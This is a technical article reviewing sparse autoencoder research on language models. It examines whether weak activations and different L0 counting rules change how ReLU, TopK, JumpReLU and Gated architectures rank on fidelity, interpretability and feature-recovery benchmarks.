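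In a related experiment, Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs, kept only the largest activations on each token, and measured squared error as they varied the number kept. For ReLU SAEs, the error kept falling until every positive activation was included. So even the smallest activations reduce the error on average, but shrinkage could explain this too.

TopK SAEs don't have this complication because they have no L1 penalty. When Gao and colleagues let slightly more than k latents through, the reconstruction error fell slightly, but with many more it rose substantially. The pre-activations just below the cut-off therefore contained useful information, while those further down made the reconstruction worse overall. But when they added a second reconstruction loss that used 4k latents during training, including more latents no longer increased the error, so small activations can be useful if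 the SAE has learned to use them.

Squared error can also exaggerate the importance of a direction in which activation vectors vary a lot. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits each latent's contribution into two parts, one along the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation) and the remainder. For the 50 latents with the largest individual effects in a Pythia-70M SAE, removing only the part along that component raised cross-entropy by a total of 0.03, while removing only the remainder raised it by 1.96. Cross-entropy is therefore better evidence than squared error of whether the model uses what a threshold removes.

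### What weak activations respond to

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic trained SAEs on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and scored how well the text that activated a latent matched the latent's supposed meaning, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for a clean match. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, called the latents "leaky" at low activations, because some fired weakly on irrelevant text and others fired unexpectedly weakly on relevant text. Burget would trust only activations above roughly 0.3 to 0.4 on the scale of Anthropic's plots, and only a small fraction of activations are that strong. A threshold at that level would discard the weak activations on relevant text along with those on irrelevant text.

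Anthropic suggested several explanations for weak activations. The model may use activation strength to represent its confidence that a concept is present. A latent may also respond weakly to related ideas, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent seemed to do for other San Francisco landmarks. Other possibilities are a poor encoder, interference between overlapping directions, or a slightly wrong interpretation of the latent. A weak activation is clearly safe to remove only if it comes from an encoder error. Interference within the language model also reaches its later layers, so removing it could change the model's predictions.

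Gao and colleagues built the token patterns mentioned earlier for SAEs on GPT-2 small. For each latent, they took up to 16 random passages that activated it and cut each to the shortest ending that still activated it. They then tested which tokens they could replace with padding and turned those into wildcards.

Recall, estimated from another 16 passages, is the share of the latent's firings that the patterns cover. Precision is the share of pattern matches on which the latent fires. TopK SAEs had over 1.5 times the recall of ReLU SAEs and more than 0.9 times their precision. For example, if a ReLU SAE had a recall of 0.40 and a precision of 0.60, a TopK SAE would have a recall above 0.60 and a precision above 0.54.

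The passages were sampled at random from all those with nonzero activations, not just the strongest, so spurious weak activations would lower recall. But the patterns only capture specific sequences of tokens, so a weak response to a related idea in different words would also count as unexplained.

One latent that recurs in Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs fires at about 14.7 on the first token of a text and much more weakly on many later tokens. The weaker activations seem to have no pattern and look clearly like noise. Gao and colleagues suspect interference with the first-token direction. Setting activations below 10 to zero would make this latent a clean detector of first tokens.

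*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar difference between ReLU and TopK on image and text embeddings with known labels. With ReLU, 13 of 15 concepts were easiest to identify by requiring several latents to be active together. For 12 of the 15 concepts, the best score across both designs came from a single TopK latent. A ReLU latent fires on every input beyond a flat boundary, even one only slightly past it, so other latents are needed to exclude poor matches. In a TopK SAE, competition between latents already excludes some of them.

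In August 2024, Anthropic compared standard SAEs with six variants, some of which remove small activations. The variants were more interpretable at the same squared error. They also did better on a test that weights each answer by activation strength. Weak activations have little effect on that test's score, so removing them can't be the only reason for the improvement.

### Testing weak and strong activations separately

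In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested interpretability at different activation strengths. They divided each latent's activations into ten equal groups, from weakest to strongest. An evaluator saw four passages from the same group and one that didn't activate the latent, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

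Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest group of activations than for the weakest, but it was well above chance even for the weakest. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% in the weakest groups. Weak activations of an interpretable latent can therefore still carry its meaning.

In another version, all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different group. A language model picked out a very weak activation among very strong ones 51% of the time. With a strong activation among weak ones, accuracy fell to around 13%, which is worse than guessing. This may be because strong activations share an obvious theme, so a weak one stands out, while weak activations have too little in common for a strong one to look unusual.

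These were TopK SAEs with k = 32, trained on the small model SmolLM2 135M. Even their weakest activations were among the 32 largest on a token, so the results may not apply to the much smaller activations that a ReLU SAE allows.

The decline in interpretability also depends on the network's training task. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares TopK SAEs with TopK transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation vector. Explanations became less accurate at weaker activations for both, but more slowly for transcoders. Some of the loss of interpretability at low activations therefore comes from the SAE's training task rather than from the language model's concepts.

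### Comparing the encoder with an iterative solver

If a weak activation reflects a real feature, a different method of computing activations should find it too. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this by keeping a trained SAE's decoder directions and replacing its encoder with an algorithm called gradient pursuit. The algorithm repeatedly picks the direction that best matches what the reconstruction is still missing, then adjusts the activations of the directions picked so far.

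The SAE had an L0 of about 40, and the researchers let the solver use the same number of latents. They then compared the SAE's and the solver's activations for one interpretable latent. The strong activations agreed closely, but the weak ones barely correlated. The solver also produced few very small activations, usually giving a latent either zero or a substantial value.

The researchers weren't sure whether the weak activations were noise or whether the two methods detected faint features differently. The comparison also covers only one latent. Some loss of correlation among weak activations is expected even if the two methods are equally accurate at all strengths. A disagreement of 0.3 barely affects the correlation among activations that range from 5 to 15, but it can hide any relationship among activations between 0 and 0.5.

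The solver isn't necessarily right when the two disagree. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with matching pursuit, a closely related algorithm, on the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*. These SAEs reconstructed the data best but recovered the true features poorly. Their explained variance rose as the features overlapped more, which suggests that they were fitting interference. The DeepMind researchers, however, used their solver only after training, so the directions could not have adapted to it.

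### Precision and recall against known features

*SynthSAEBench* also shows how often a latent fires when its feature is absent and how often it fails to fire when the feature is present. Its standard data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45.

SAEs with a higher L0 had higher recall and lower precision. The best F1 score, which combines the two, was about 0.88. It came from a Matryoshka SAE, whose first latents must also be able to reconstruct the input without the rest. Separate classifiers trained on the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features (precision 0.980, recall 0.968). The activation vectors therefore contain enough information to detect nearly all occurrences of these features with few false positives.

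However, the comparison favours the classifiers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned a separate decision threshold for each classifier to maximise its F1, but they used a threshold of zero for every SAE latent. Tuning the threshold for each latent might close part of the gap. Raising the threshold on a trained SAE cannot improve recall, so any gain would have to come from better precision.

How much recall drops depends on how much feature strengths vary. In the standard data, strengths are usually close to 4 or 5, and interference from 34 features has a standard deviation of about 0.95. A cut-off between 0.95 and 4 therefore removes most false positives and few real detections.

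Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the standard deviation of feature strengths from 0.5 to 10. At high values, F1 fell for every SAE, which they attribute to the difficulty of telling a faint feature from interference. The most extreme setting probably overstates the problem. With an average strength of 4 or 5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the strengths are negative, and the data generator sets them to zero. These features still count as present by the paper's definition, although they add nothing to the activation vector.

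### Why weak activations may still matter

Weak activations could be mostly noise and still include some that matter. In the earlier example with a bias of −3, each token has 22 false positives. Suppose each token also has two real features with activations of similar size. A threshold that removes all 22 false positives would probably remove the two real features as well, even though 92% of the removed activations would be noise.

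The size of a latent's activation also doesn't reliably indicate how much the latent affects the output. In an example from *Scaling Monosemanticity* that Burget quotes, only three of the ten most strongly active latents were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect. In a more controlled comparison from *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine selected latents lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random latents that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average.

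Small activations can also matter together, especially if their directions are similar and their contributions add up. Someone who looked only at strong activations would miss a concept spread over the weak activations of several latents.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, removed differences in activation strength by training networks whose latents could only be 0 or 1. They mainly used transcoders with an added linear connection from input to output. In a non-binary version, one latent fired inside Python docstrings in the top 70% of its activation range, but in many different contexts below that. Binary latents were more interpretable on average, but cross-entropy was higher.

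Some of the binary latents also fired extremely often and were hard to interpret. One fired on more than half of all tokens, while no latent in the ordinary version fired on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted latents by how often they fired, the binary version was no longer more interpretable. They suspect that information usually stored in weak activations had moved into the very frequent latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that such latents have real functions in language models and aren't just a training artefact.

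If Quirke and colleagues are right, weak activations carry information that the network needs, even if people can't easily interpret it. But making latents binary also removes the differences between strong activations, so the rise in cross-entropy doesn't measure the value of the weak ones alone.

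## Whether a different count changes the ranking of architectures

Under strict L0, ReLU SAEs rank below SAEs whose encoders have a threshold. Ignoring tiny activations would narrow the gap but probably not close it, because ReLU SAEs also shrink their activations, and changing the count doesn't correct that. The evidence for this is indirect, since the main published comparisons all rank architectures by strict L0.

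### Rankings under strict L0

Gao and colleagues compared activation functions on GPT-2 small. With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower squared error than ReLU at the same L0, and about the same error as Gated. TopK also beat ProLU, which has a JumpReLU-style threshold but learns it with a different substitute gradient. With 131,072 latents, TopK had the smallest rise in cross-entropy for a given L0. TopK's lead over ReLU also grew with the size of the dictionary. Even at the same squared error, a TopK SAE did less damage to the model's predictions than a ReLU SAE.

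In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared three SAE architectures whose encoders use thresholds (JumpReLU, Gated and TopK), but not ReLU. They trained the SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. At a given L0, JumpReLU consistently beat Gated and was at least as good as TopK, often slightly better.

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs in SAEBench. For SAEs with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the ranking below an L0 of 100 was, from best to worst, BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. The last two are the designs without a threshold, since p-annealing keeps the ReLU encoder but gradually changes the penalty during training from L1 to something closer to a count. Between L0s of 100 and 500, the other five were nearly equal, and p-annealing and ReLU still did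 worse.

SAEBench ranks TopK above JumpReLU, whereas *Jumping Ahead* finds JumpReLU equal or better. Training length may explain part of the difference. *Jumping Ahead* trained its autoencoders on 8 billion tokens and SAEBench on 500 million, and with the original JumpReLU recipe, L0 can take about a billion tokens to start changing. The two papers also use different language models.

The Gated SAE paper has the most detailed figures for ReLU. On the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report a loss recovered of 97.15% for a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 27.8, and 98.53% for a Gated SAE with an L0 of 28.0. The difference looks small because loss recovered is measured against zeroing the residual stream, which is a very poor baseline. The ReLU SAE raises cross-entropy by 0.49, almost twice the Gated SAE's 0.25. The ReLU SAE also had 50% more latents, to make up for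 the extra compute that Gated training needs.

### How many latents would have to be negligible

The table below uses the same data to compare each ReLU SAE's L0 with that of a Gated SAE at the same site that has almost exactly the same cross-entropy. The last column gives the share of the ReLU SAE's active latents that would have to be removable without worsening the cross-entropy for a recount to make the two L0s equal.

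| Site at layer 20 of Gemma 7B | Rise in cross-entropy | ReLU L0 | Gated L0 | Share that would have to be free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.49 | 27.8 | 12.3 | 56% |
| Attention output | 0.0042 | 32.6 | 14.8 | 55% |
| Attention output | 0.0022 | 97.3 | 55.2 | 43% |
| MLP output | 0.0141 | 321.1 | 46.6 | 85% |

The MLP row probably overstates the problem, because only 57% of that ReLU SAE's latents ever fired, a sign of poor training. In the other rows, about half of the active latents would have to be negligible for the ranking to change. This is possible, since 22 of the 45 active latents (49%) were false positives in the earlier worked example with an encoder bias of −3. If real SAEs resembled that example, and removing the false positives did not hurt performance, the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 97.3 would overtake the Gated one and the other three would not.

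Removing latents usually raises cross-entropy, however, so a tie would require removing more of them. If cross-entropy rose by a further 0.08, the residual-stream SAE in the first row would have to drop to an L0 of 10.0 to tie with a Gated SAE, losing 64% of its active latents. If it rose by 0.17, the SAE would have to drop to 8.2, losing 71%. In the Pythia-70M test, removing half of the active latents raised cross-entropy by about 0.08, and half is somewhat less than the 64% a tie would require at that rise. Pythia-70M is a much smaller model with a much worse baseline, though, so this result may not carry over to Gemma 7B.

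A recount can matter a lot when the frontier is flat. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4 as a function of the number of latents and k. For 131,072 latents, it gives a normalised squared error of 0.390 at k = 50 and 0.349 at k = 100, so doubling the number of active latents lowers the error by only about a tenth. Suppose a ReLU SAE with a strict L0 of 100 had an error of 0.390, 12% above that of the TopK SAE with the same count. If half of its active latents were negligible, its recounted L0 would be 50 and its error would equal that of the TopK SAE at k = 50. A new count can therefore eliminate a modest difference in error, but the larger differences in the Gemma 7B data are harder to explain this way.

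### Thresholding ReLU SAEs after training

In the tests described earlier, Gao and colleagues reduced the L0 of trained SAEs either by keeping the same number of top activations on every token or by keeping only activations above a fixed threshold. For ReLU SAEs, the two methods gave nearly the same error at each L0.

A ReLU SAE trained with a weak L1 penalty and then cut down in this way sometimes had a lower error than one trained with a stronger penalty to a similar L0. Researchers usually draw the ReLU curve with one trained SAE per penalty, so comparisons that use only this curve can understate how well ReLU SAEs perform at a given L0.

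The Gemma 7B data suggest why thresholding can work better than a stronger penalty. Between two of the ReLU SAEs on the residual stream at layer 20, a stronger penalty lowered L0 from 27.8 to 21.3 and raised cross-entropy by 0.24. Thresholding the denser SAE would give a better result if removing its 6.5 weakest latents per token raised cross-entropy by less than 0.24. This condition is easy to meet because a stronger penalty also shrinks the remaining activations, while a threshold leaves them unchanged.

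Improving on the usual ReLU curve is much easier than matching TopK. Gao and colleagues discuss the thresholded SAE only in comparison with other ReLU SAEs, and they don't state how close it comes to an SAE trained with TopK. Their finding therefore shows that the usual ReLU curve can be improved, but not that the ranking changes.

A fair comparison would also allow every architecture to be cut down to fewer active latents after training. TopK SAEs can be cut down too, to any count below the k used in training. Adding the second loss with 4k latents makes them usable over a wider range of counts, but slightly worse at k itself.

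### Dense dictionaries at low counts

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a similar advantage for dense ReLU SAEs. They trained ReLU SAEs with different L1 penalties on a one-layer language model and again replaced each encoder with their solver, gradient pursuit, so they could test every dictionary at every L0. The best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 99, and it beat dictionaries from sparser SAEs even when the solver could use only a few latents. A random dictionary of the same size did very badly, so the solver alone doesn't explain the results.

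A follow-up check used the SAE's own encoder, keeping only the k largest activations on each token, and gave a similar result. At 20 active latents, an SAE trained with about 100 active latents had a higher loss recovered than one trained to use 20.

Appendix results in the Gated SAE paper suggest that tiny activations may be partly responsible. Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran the solver on dictionaries from both architectures. When the solver could use 30 latents, the best ReLU dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of about 100. Gated dictionaries often did best when the solver could use about as many latents as the L0 they were trained with. The researchers warn that the ReLU result could be an artefact, because L0 is sensitive to noise and ReLU SAEs tend to have a fair number of very weak activations.

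Suppose that a ReLU SAE with a strict L0 of 100 has 30 substantial activations and 70 tiny ones per token. Its directions have then learned to reconstruct activation vectors mostly from 30 latents at a time, which would explain why they do well when the solver uses 30. A ReLU SAE with a strict L0 of 30 might have only ten substantial activations. In that case, "train dense, then prune" would amount to training at the right density and correcting the count. Counting activations above a tolerance in both SAEs would test this explanation.

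The DeepMind researchers similarly warned that part of the solver's advantage over the SAE's encoder comes from how L0 is counted. The solver produces few very small activations, so it has more useful ones than the encoder at the same strict L0.

A reader suggested checking this by setting all activations below a threshold, perhaps 3 on the scale of the published plot, to zero for both methods and comparing them again. The reader expected the solver's advantage to disappear because they thought it came from uninterpretable adjustments at low activation levels.

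One of the researchers was confident that the solver would keep its advantage over the encoder under a different count. The team had already compared the solver with two corrected versions of the encoder. The first kept the encoder's k largest activations and refitted their strengths, and the second learned a correction for shrinkage. The solver consistently beat both, which the researcher took as evidence that it selects better latents. The researcher also expected the proposed threshold to have little effect on the solver, and doubted that the encoder's weak activations were interesting.

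Refitting the k largest activations comes close to the suggested test, because it removes weak activations from the encoder's count and corrects the shrinkage in the rest. It is therefore good evidence that tiny activations don't explain all of the solver's lead. But the reply gives no result for the rounding test itself, and the solver isn't an architecture that anyone would rank on a normal frontier plot. The same test on ReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs would be more useful for choosing between them.

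### Separating extra counts from shrinkage

Tiny activations raise a ReLU SAE's L0, which moves it to the right on a frontier plot. Shrinkage makes its reconstruction worse. Leaving tiny activations out of the count can correct the horizontal position, but it doesn't change the reconstruction.

In the worked example with a bias of −3, setting the false positives to zero lowers L0 from 45 to 23 but leaves a squared error of about 9%, because the true activations are still 7 instead of 10. Restoring them to 10 would remove nearly all of that error. An evaluator who only changed the count would still find the reconstruction much worse than that of a JumpReLU SAE with the same 23 latents at full strength.

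Gao and colleagues measured how much the activations could be improved. They recorded which latents the encoder activated on each token, then kept the decoder fixed and searched for the non-negative activations of those latents that minimised squared error. In ReLU SAEs, the activations rose on average, as expected if the L1 penalty had shrunk them. In TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and not biased upward.

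The new strengths noticeably improved squared error and cross-entropy for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. They closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK, however, so shrinkage doesn't fully explain why ReLU ranks lower at a given L0. The rest of the gap could come from worse directions, a worse choice of latents, or weak activations that add to the count.

The search could also help distinguish these explanations. It doesn't allow negative activations, so it can push an unhelpful latent's activation to exactly zero. If many weak activations ended up at zero, a recount would give a lower L0, and the reconstruction would also be better. If they grew instead, the latents were probably useful but activated too weakly.

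The rescale-and-shift experiment in the Gated SAE paper did not change which latents were active, so every false positive stayed in the count. These false positives may explain part of the gap that remained after the correction, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute to worse directions.

The correction can make false positives worse. With a bias of −3, adding 3 back to each active latent restores a true activation from 7 to 10, but also raises a false positive from 0.28 to 3.28. Training therefore has to compromise between restoring true activations and enlarging false positives. Part of the remaining gap could come from a threshold that is too low for activations at full strength, rather than from poor directions. Raising the threshold and then relearning the scale and shift would show how much of the gap is due to the threshold.

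The solver experiments support the same conclusion. When gradient pursuit replaced both encoders, the best ReLU dictionary (from an SAE with an L0 of about 99) was comparable to the best Gated dictionary (from an SAE with an L0 of about 20). Gated dictionaries had a small but real advantage at most of the L0s tested. So on this one-layer model, ReLU training could find directions almost as good as those from Gated training if the L1 penalty was weak enough.

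Most of Gated's advantage there must then come from its encoder, either from which latents it activates or from how strongly it activates them. The gap between the encoder and the solver was also smaller for Gated SAEs than for ReLU SAEs, including ReLU SAEs with the learned scale and shift. A weakly penalised ReLU SAE with a threshold and refitted strengths might come fairly close to a Gated SAE at the same L0, but those additions would change the encoder, not just how its L0 is counted. The Rational SAE makes the same kind of change more thoroughly, and it greatly improved ReLU SAEs while their strict L0 stayed nearly constant.

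### Rankings among encoders with a threshold

Using a tolerance would probably affect the order of JumpReLU, Gated and TopK less than it affects their distance from ReLU. If the smallest nonzero activation in each SAE is above the tolerance, none of the L0 counts change. Differences between the SAEs' smallest activations matter when the tolerance is higher or when one of the thresholds is close to zero.

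Ignoring activations below a small tolerance could lower TopK's measured L0 on simple tokens, because the count would leave out the weakest of the extra latents that fill its k places. BatchTopK's L0 should fall less, which would narrow its lead over TopK in SAEBench. JumpReLU's L0 could also fall if short training left some of its thresholds close to their tiny starting values. The SAEBench ranking isn't enough to tell whether either effect is large.

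Latents that fire very often could also change the ranking. In *Jumping Ahead*, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs tended to have more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These latents were never more than 0.06% of the dictionary, but in a dictionary of 131,072 that could be 78 latents, which would add at least 7.8 to L0 in SAEs whose total L0 was below 100. A tolerance would favour JumpReLU and TopK over Gated if most of these firings were weak, but would change nothing if they were strong.

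These latents may also partly explain why JumpReLU reconstructs so well. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that penalizing them could push JumpReLU's curve back towards Gated's. Gated SAEs might already be close to the best possible frontier for SAEs without such latents.

The same paper includes a count that depends on what latents do to the model's output instead of on how large their activations are. For each active latent, Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the effect on the score that the model gives to the correct next token:

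y_i = f_i (d_i · g)

Here g is the gradient of that score with respect to the activation vector x, after subtracting the average score over all tokens. The product y_i estimates how much the latent's contribution changes the score. Dividing the absolute value of each effect by their total gives shares p_i that add up to 1. The effective number of latents is then

effective number = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

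If four latents have equal effects, the effective number is 4. If one accounts for 97% of the total effect and the others for 1% each, it is about 1.2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues divide this number by strict L0 to measure how evenly the effects are spread. In the second example, the ratio is 0.3.

The ratio rose with L0 in all three architectures, most strongly for TopK. Gated and JumpReLU were almost identical, except on the residual stream at layer 31. Plotting against the effective number would therefore shift TopK's dense SAEs further right, relative to its sparse ones, than it would for the other two architectures. This would tend to help JumpReLU, which already matched or slightly beat TopK, so the two would probably keep their order.

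A tolerance could help TopK while the effective number hurts it, because the two rules treat different latents as negligible. A large activation has almost no effect on the effective number if the next-token score is insensitive to its direction, whereas a small activation along an important direction can have a large effect. The estimate also covers only the next token and assumes that the score changes linearly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues caution against using it to judge the quality of latents.

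Recounting would also move points on plots of other metrics. In SAEBench, ReLU SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 scored highest on a test of detecting a labelled concept from a single latent. Karvonen and colleagues note that this L0 is above the usual range of 20 to 200. If a tolerance lowered the count for one of these SAEs from 250 to 120, ReLU would have a top score inside the usual range even though the SAE's latents had not changed. On four other tests of how well SAEs keep concepts separate, every other design beat ReLU, and a shift along the L0 axis might not change that.

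### When a lower count is worse

All these comparisons assume that, at equal fidelity, fewer active latents are better. *Sparse but Wrong* challenges this with synthetic data in which the correct latents are known. In a small example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five orthogonal features, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four.

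A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly. Another SAE started at the correct solution but was trained with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from the solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature's direction. When the correlation was negative, these latents took on a negative part of that direction instead. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly include a negative component of the Harry Potter direction because the two rarely appear together.

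The mixing lowers the error. If an SAE doesn't have enough active latents to represent every feature, a latent that includes part of a correlated feature often reconstructs some of what is missing. In a larger example with 50 features and an average of 11 present, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0 limit had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, below the true L0, the correct solution isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it regardless of where it starts.

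On a frontier plot, the correct SAE would rank below the wrong one at every L0 below 11. A better count wouldn't change this, because the features are orthogonal and so no interference produces tiny false positives. The problem comes from comparing fidelity at a low L0, whichever counting rule is used.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs whose L0 started at either 20 or 2 and moved gradually to 11. The SAE that started too high ended up learning the correct features, but in the one that started too low, many latents were still wrong at the end. This offers another possible explanation for the DeepMind result. Dictionaries from dense ReLU SAEs might do better at low counts because training never forced them to mix features.

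The two sets of results partly conflict. On the artificial data, the SAE trained at the low L0 had a lower error than the correct SAE pruned to that L0, but in the DeepMind experiments the denser dictionary did better. The artificial SAEs used BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty and therefore no L1 shrinkage. The advantage of training dense and then pruning may therefore depend partly on problems specific to L1 training, including its inflated counts.

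Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and measured how well a few latents could detect labelled concepts. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200 in both models, so the many published SAEs with an L0 below 100 may be too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose a check that does not depend on the size of activations, the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so the check is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the optimum.

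SAEBench also gives little reason to always prefer fewer latents. On two of its tests of whether SAEs keep concepts separate, SAEs did better at L0s above 400, while interpretability scores were often better at low L0. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. But L0 can also be too high. Gao and colleagues found that detection of known concepts got worse at k = 512 on GPT-2 small, where activation vectors have 768 entries.

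The counting rule matters for these targets too. The peak near 200 comes from BatchTopK SAEs, which exclude most weak activations. A ReLU SAE with a strict L0 of 200 might have only 100 substantial activations per token and 100 tiny ones. It would meet the target by strict L0 but could be far too sparse by tolerance L0. Raising the L1 penalty to lower strict L0 would then remove some false positives, but leave even fewer latents to represent the features actually present.
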